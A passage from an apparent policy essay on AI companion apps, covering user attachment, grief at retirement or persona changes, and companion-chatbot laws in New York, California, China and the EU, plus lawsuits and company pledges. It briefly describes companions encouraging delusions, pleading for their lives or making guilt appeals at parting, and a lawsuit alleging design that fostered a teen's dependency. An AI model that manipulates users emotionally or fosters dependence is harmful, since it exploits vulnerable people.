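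Attachment bonds are selective, meaning they form with a particular individual, so designers owe a dependent user some continuity in the companion's persona. They can still replace the underlying model if they keep the companion's manner recognisable or leave the old version available for a while. Continuity can conflict with safety, however. If a companion encourages a user's delusions, the company should change it quickly, and the most it can offer the user is an honest explanation.

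Khan and Blagrove think that offering a replacement companion stops helping once a user's tie is selective, because the user's preference comes from a history with one partner. For the man who has talked to Iris every evening for a year, a free subscription to a different companion would be like a new puppy for someone whose dog has just died. He may come to love the new companion, but that wouldn't undo the loss of Iris.

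Exporting his chat history would help the man more than just getting a new companion, if only because he wouldn't have to explain his divorce again. But former GPT-4o users found that a companion may not feel the same on another model, even with its saved memories. A useful export would include the instructions that define the character as well as the conversations.

If a companion helps someone fall asleep or stay calm, reducing its use gradually over several weeks gives them time to find other ways to do so, much as a doctor tapers a pill. People can lose a living partner suddenly and permanently, as in a car crash, so Khan and Blagrove overstate their case when they argue that losing an AI this way has no biological equivalent because illness, distance or the hope of reunion usually softens a loss between living partners. One difference is that a crash victim's family can expect sympathy,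 while people who mourn an AI often hide it for fear of ridicule, and the companion they would normally turn to for comfort may be the one that has changed.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed endings that try to address these problems. They draw on research into ambiguous loss, in which someone is neither fully present nor fully gone, and on a theory that people recover from bereavement by alternating between grieving and getting on with life. Their paper includes mock-ups based on four principles:

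- **Closure.** A companion in the form of a cloud has a limited lifespan, which the user knows about from the start.
- **Recovery.** The companion helps the user work towards personal goals and practise relationships in the real world.
- **Practice.** Role-play has clear limits, and the app marks it as fiction.
- **Human connection.** When the companion ends, the user keeps social skills that are useful with other people.

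The cloud is a sensible design for someone who wants to practise conversation for a few months, but it is less suitable for someone who wants lasting company. Deciding for adults that they shouldn't have lasting company would go well beyond reasonable care. The mock-ups are also untested and meant as starting points for discussion. They are based partly on the finding that users who ended the relationship themselves found more closure, but those users may have been readier to leave. A farewell scene could also do harm if the companion pleaded for its life. De Freitas wants designers to remove simulated distress and guilt appeals at parting, because they exploit the caregiving system, but to keep the availability and empathy that support a secure attachment.

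An attachment figure serves as a safe haven, someone to turn to for comfort and protection in distress. Khan and Blagrove want artificial companions to direct users' distress to other people, so that the system isn't the only protector. A daily companion could do this well before a crisis, for example by asking a user whether she has told her sister about a diagnosis.

Children need extra care because they are still learning whom to turn to and how to calm themselves. Khan and Blagrove oppose experiments that deliberately separate a robot from children, care-home residents or older people who need assistance. They also worry that care homes will use evidence of bonds with robots as an excuse to employ fewer staff.

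### New York and California

American lawmakers have concentrated on children, suicide and disclosure. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), in effect since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that the companion is not human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and every three hours during a long one. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

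The law covers systems that simulate a lasting relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which could include many general assistants that people use for companionship.

California's definition is broader. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer-service bots. Its main requirements are:

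- **All users.** Operators need a published protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human.
- **Known minors.** Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the child to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.
- **Reporting.** From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

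Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. New York's law authorizes only the attorney general to take action.

These disclosure rules protect people from mistaking software for a person, but they do much less about dependence, since users can grow close to a companion while knowing what it is. Newer laws address how the relationship is designed. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a California statute that replaces SB 243's rules for minors, mostly from July 2027. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, submit to independent audits, and turn off lasting conversational memory and push notifications by default.

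Turning off memory makes sense if a shared history helps create a selective tie. But a child who already has such a tie could lose part of it on the day the company complies, so a gradual transition would be safer for existing users than a sudden one.

New York has gone further still. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law in October that will ban a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour for users under 18 from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, these include implying a relationship with the user, making emotional appeals and flattering them. Providers will also have to check ages and offer at least one method that doesn't depend on government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

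Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) puts the maximum civil penalty at $25,000, and Levy adds that a chatbot could be shut down and its data destroyed. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. For example, a chatbot's telling a crying 12-year-old "I'm glad you told me" might count as either.

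According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve states had companion-chatbot laws by September 2026. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require disclosure and a crisis protocol, and most add protections for minors, which generally include measures against manipulation and emotional dependency. Connecticut's unusually strict law bans companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors at all if they could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise in deciding what more to do for someone who stays suicidal after a referral.

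### China's rules and the July shutdowns

China is the main exception to the focus on children and crises, because its rules also protect adults. Five government bodies issued the rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character and provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not induce emotional dependence or addiction, use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions, or design a service to replace real social contact.

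Several other provisions closely match the duties derived from bonding research:

- When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and must not prolong the interaction.
- Users can copy and delete their chat history.
- A provider that closes a service must tell users in advance, or promptly if advance notice is impossible.
- If a user's life is in danger, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
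- Minors can't have virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services.

Providers must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The maximum fine is only about $30,000, even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. In serious cases, authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much greater threat to a large company than the fine.

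The first weeks showed how rules against dependence can hurt people who are already dependent. On the day the rules took effect, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen shut down user-created characters. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that users got only ten days' notice. The rules don't ban companions for adults, and Yicai Global's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* reports that the companies blamed the shutdowns on uncertainty about how the rules would apply. One user told Fortune (2026) that it was as if parents had forced the couple apart, adding, "but I still miss him".

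Doubao let users read their old conversations until 15 October and advised them to save the text by taking screenshots or exporting it. TechNode (2026) describes a similar transition period for Qwen, but The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* reports that Qwen's users got none. Neither app let users take a character elsewhere. The shutdowns may well have complied with the rules on notice and copying, since Latham & Watkins mention no minimum notice period, but a chat log is a poor substitute for the character.

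### Vulnerability and data in the European Union

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if they distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies to companies that supply these systems and organisations that use them. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

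Khan and Blagrove note that regulators lack a standard test for this kind of exploitation, and suggest that proof of bodily or emotional dependence in a vulnerable person could serve as one. Such proof would be useful evidence, but dependence alone doesn't show exploitation, because a disabled man may rely on a companion that treats him well. An app that detected his dependence and then charged him more to keep talking would be a much clearer case of exploitation. Loneliness may not count as a "social situation", so the ban may not cover a lonely adult who is healthy and prosperous. Since August 2026, the Act has also required chatbot providers to disclose that users are dealing with a machine.

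Khan and Blagrove also read Article 20 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as giving users a right to export a relationship's history. The article lets people take their personal data in a format other software can read, but it covers only data the person has provided. A user's own messages clearly qualify, but the companion's replies and the settings that define its character may not. Another company also doesn't have to accept the file and recreate the companion.

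### Where the lawsuits stand

The best-known lawsuits concern young people whom chatbots allegedly harmed. After a 14-year-old Character.AI user died by suicide, a lawsuit alleged that the platform's design had encouraged emotional dependency without adequate safeguards. AlgeriaTech reports that in January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled several cases involving minors. Settlements can compensate families, but they don't decide whether encouraging dependence makes a product legally defective.

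Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws. All these cases are about harm from using a chatbot, so even a victory for the plaintiffs might do little for a user whose companion disappears. It could also encourage companies to reduce their legal risk by abruptly restricting their chatbots.

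### What companies have promised

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models. It distinguishes ordinary use from exclusive attachment that harms a user's relationships or wellbeing or interferes with their obligations. It estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week, then more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. The policy covers how a model should respond to such users, but it doesn't commit the company to keeping that model available.

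Anthropic's published principles for its model Claude allow it to give emotional support while helping the person find other sources of support. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that users who value a particular model lose something when it is retired. Preservation makes it possible to bring a model back one day, but doesn't give users access to it in the meantime.

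Character.AI came closest to a gradual ending when it barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025. It announced the ban about four weeks ahead, limited these users to two hours of chat a day, and then lowered the limit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues supported the ban but reported that some users still described it as "absolute hell". They also found that no major platform had deliberately designed an ending for its users. Reducing the hours gradually addresses habit and daily comfort, but young users may also have needed help finding someone else to talk to.

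### Does any law require continuity?

The table compares each duty with the closest rule among these laws.

| Duty | Closest rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | China requires advance notice of closure | A minimum period, and notice of personality changes |
| Continuity of persona | None specific to companions | A duty to keep the old version available for a time |
| Exportable history | The GDPR and China's right to copy chats | A way to move the character as well |
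| Gradual ending | None | Any transition for people who rely on the companion |
| Freedom to leave | China bans obstructing a user's exit | Similar protection for adults in most American states |
| Routing distress to people | Crisis referrals in American states, emergency contacts in China | Help with loneliness or distress before it becomes a crisis |
| Care for children | Age checks and limits on design in California, New York and China | Support for children who lose a companion they already have |

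Khan and Blagrove wrote that no regulation requires companies to maintain a retired system, keep its persona stable through updates, or give notice in proportion to its time in use. They appear to be right, though China's notice rule is a partial exception. They contrasted these companies with makers of medical devices, who have strict obligations when they withdraw a product that patients depend on.

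General consumer law helps a little. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital content and services, a company must give consumers advance notice of any change that harms their use in more than a minor way. They can then cancel free of charge, unless the company lets them keep the old version at no extra cost. A colder personality might count as such a change. But the right to cancel is of little use to someone who wants the old companion back, and the company does not have to restore it if it lets them cancel.

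A law on continuity could require several months' notice, access to the old version during that time unless it is dangerous, and an export that includes the character. It wouldn't have to make companies keep every companion running indefinitely. The hardest case is a start-up that runs out of money, because it can't pay for servers during the notice period. EU law already makes companies that sell package holidays insure against insolvency, so that customers aren't stranded abroad. Companies that make companion apps could similarly set aside enough money to keep the apps running for a few months after the business fails.
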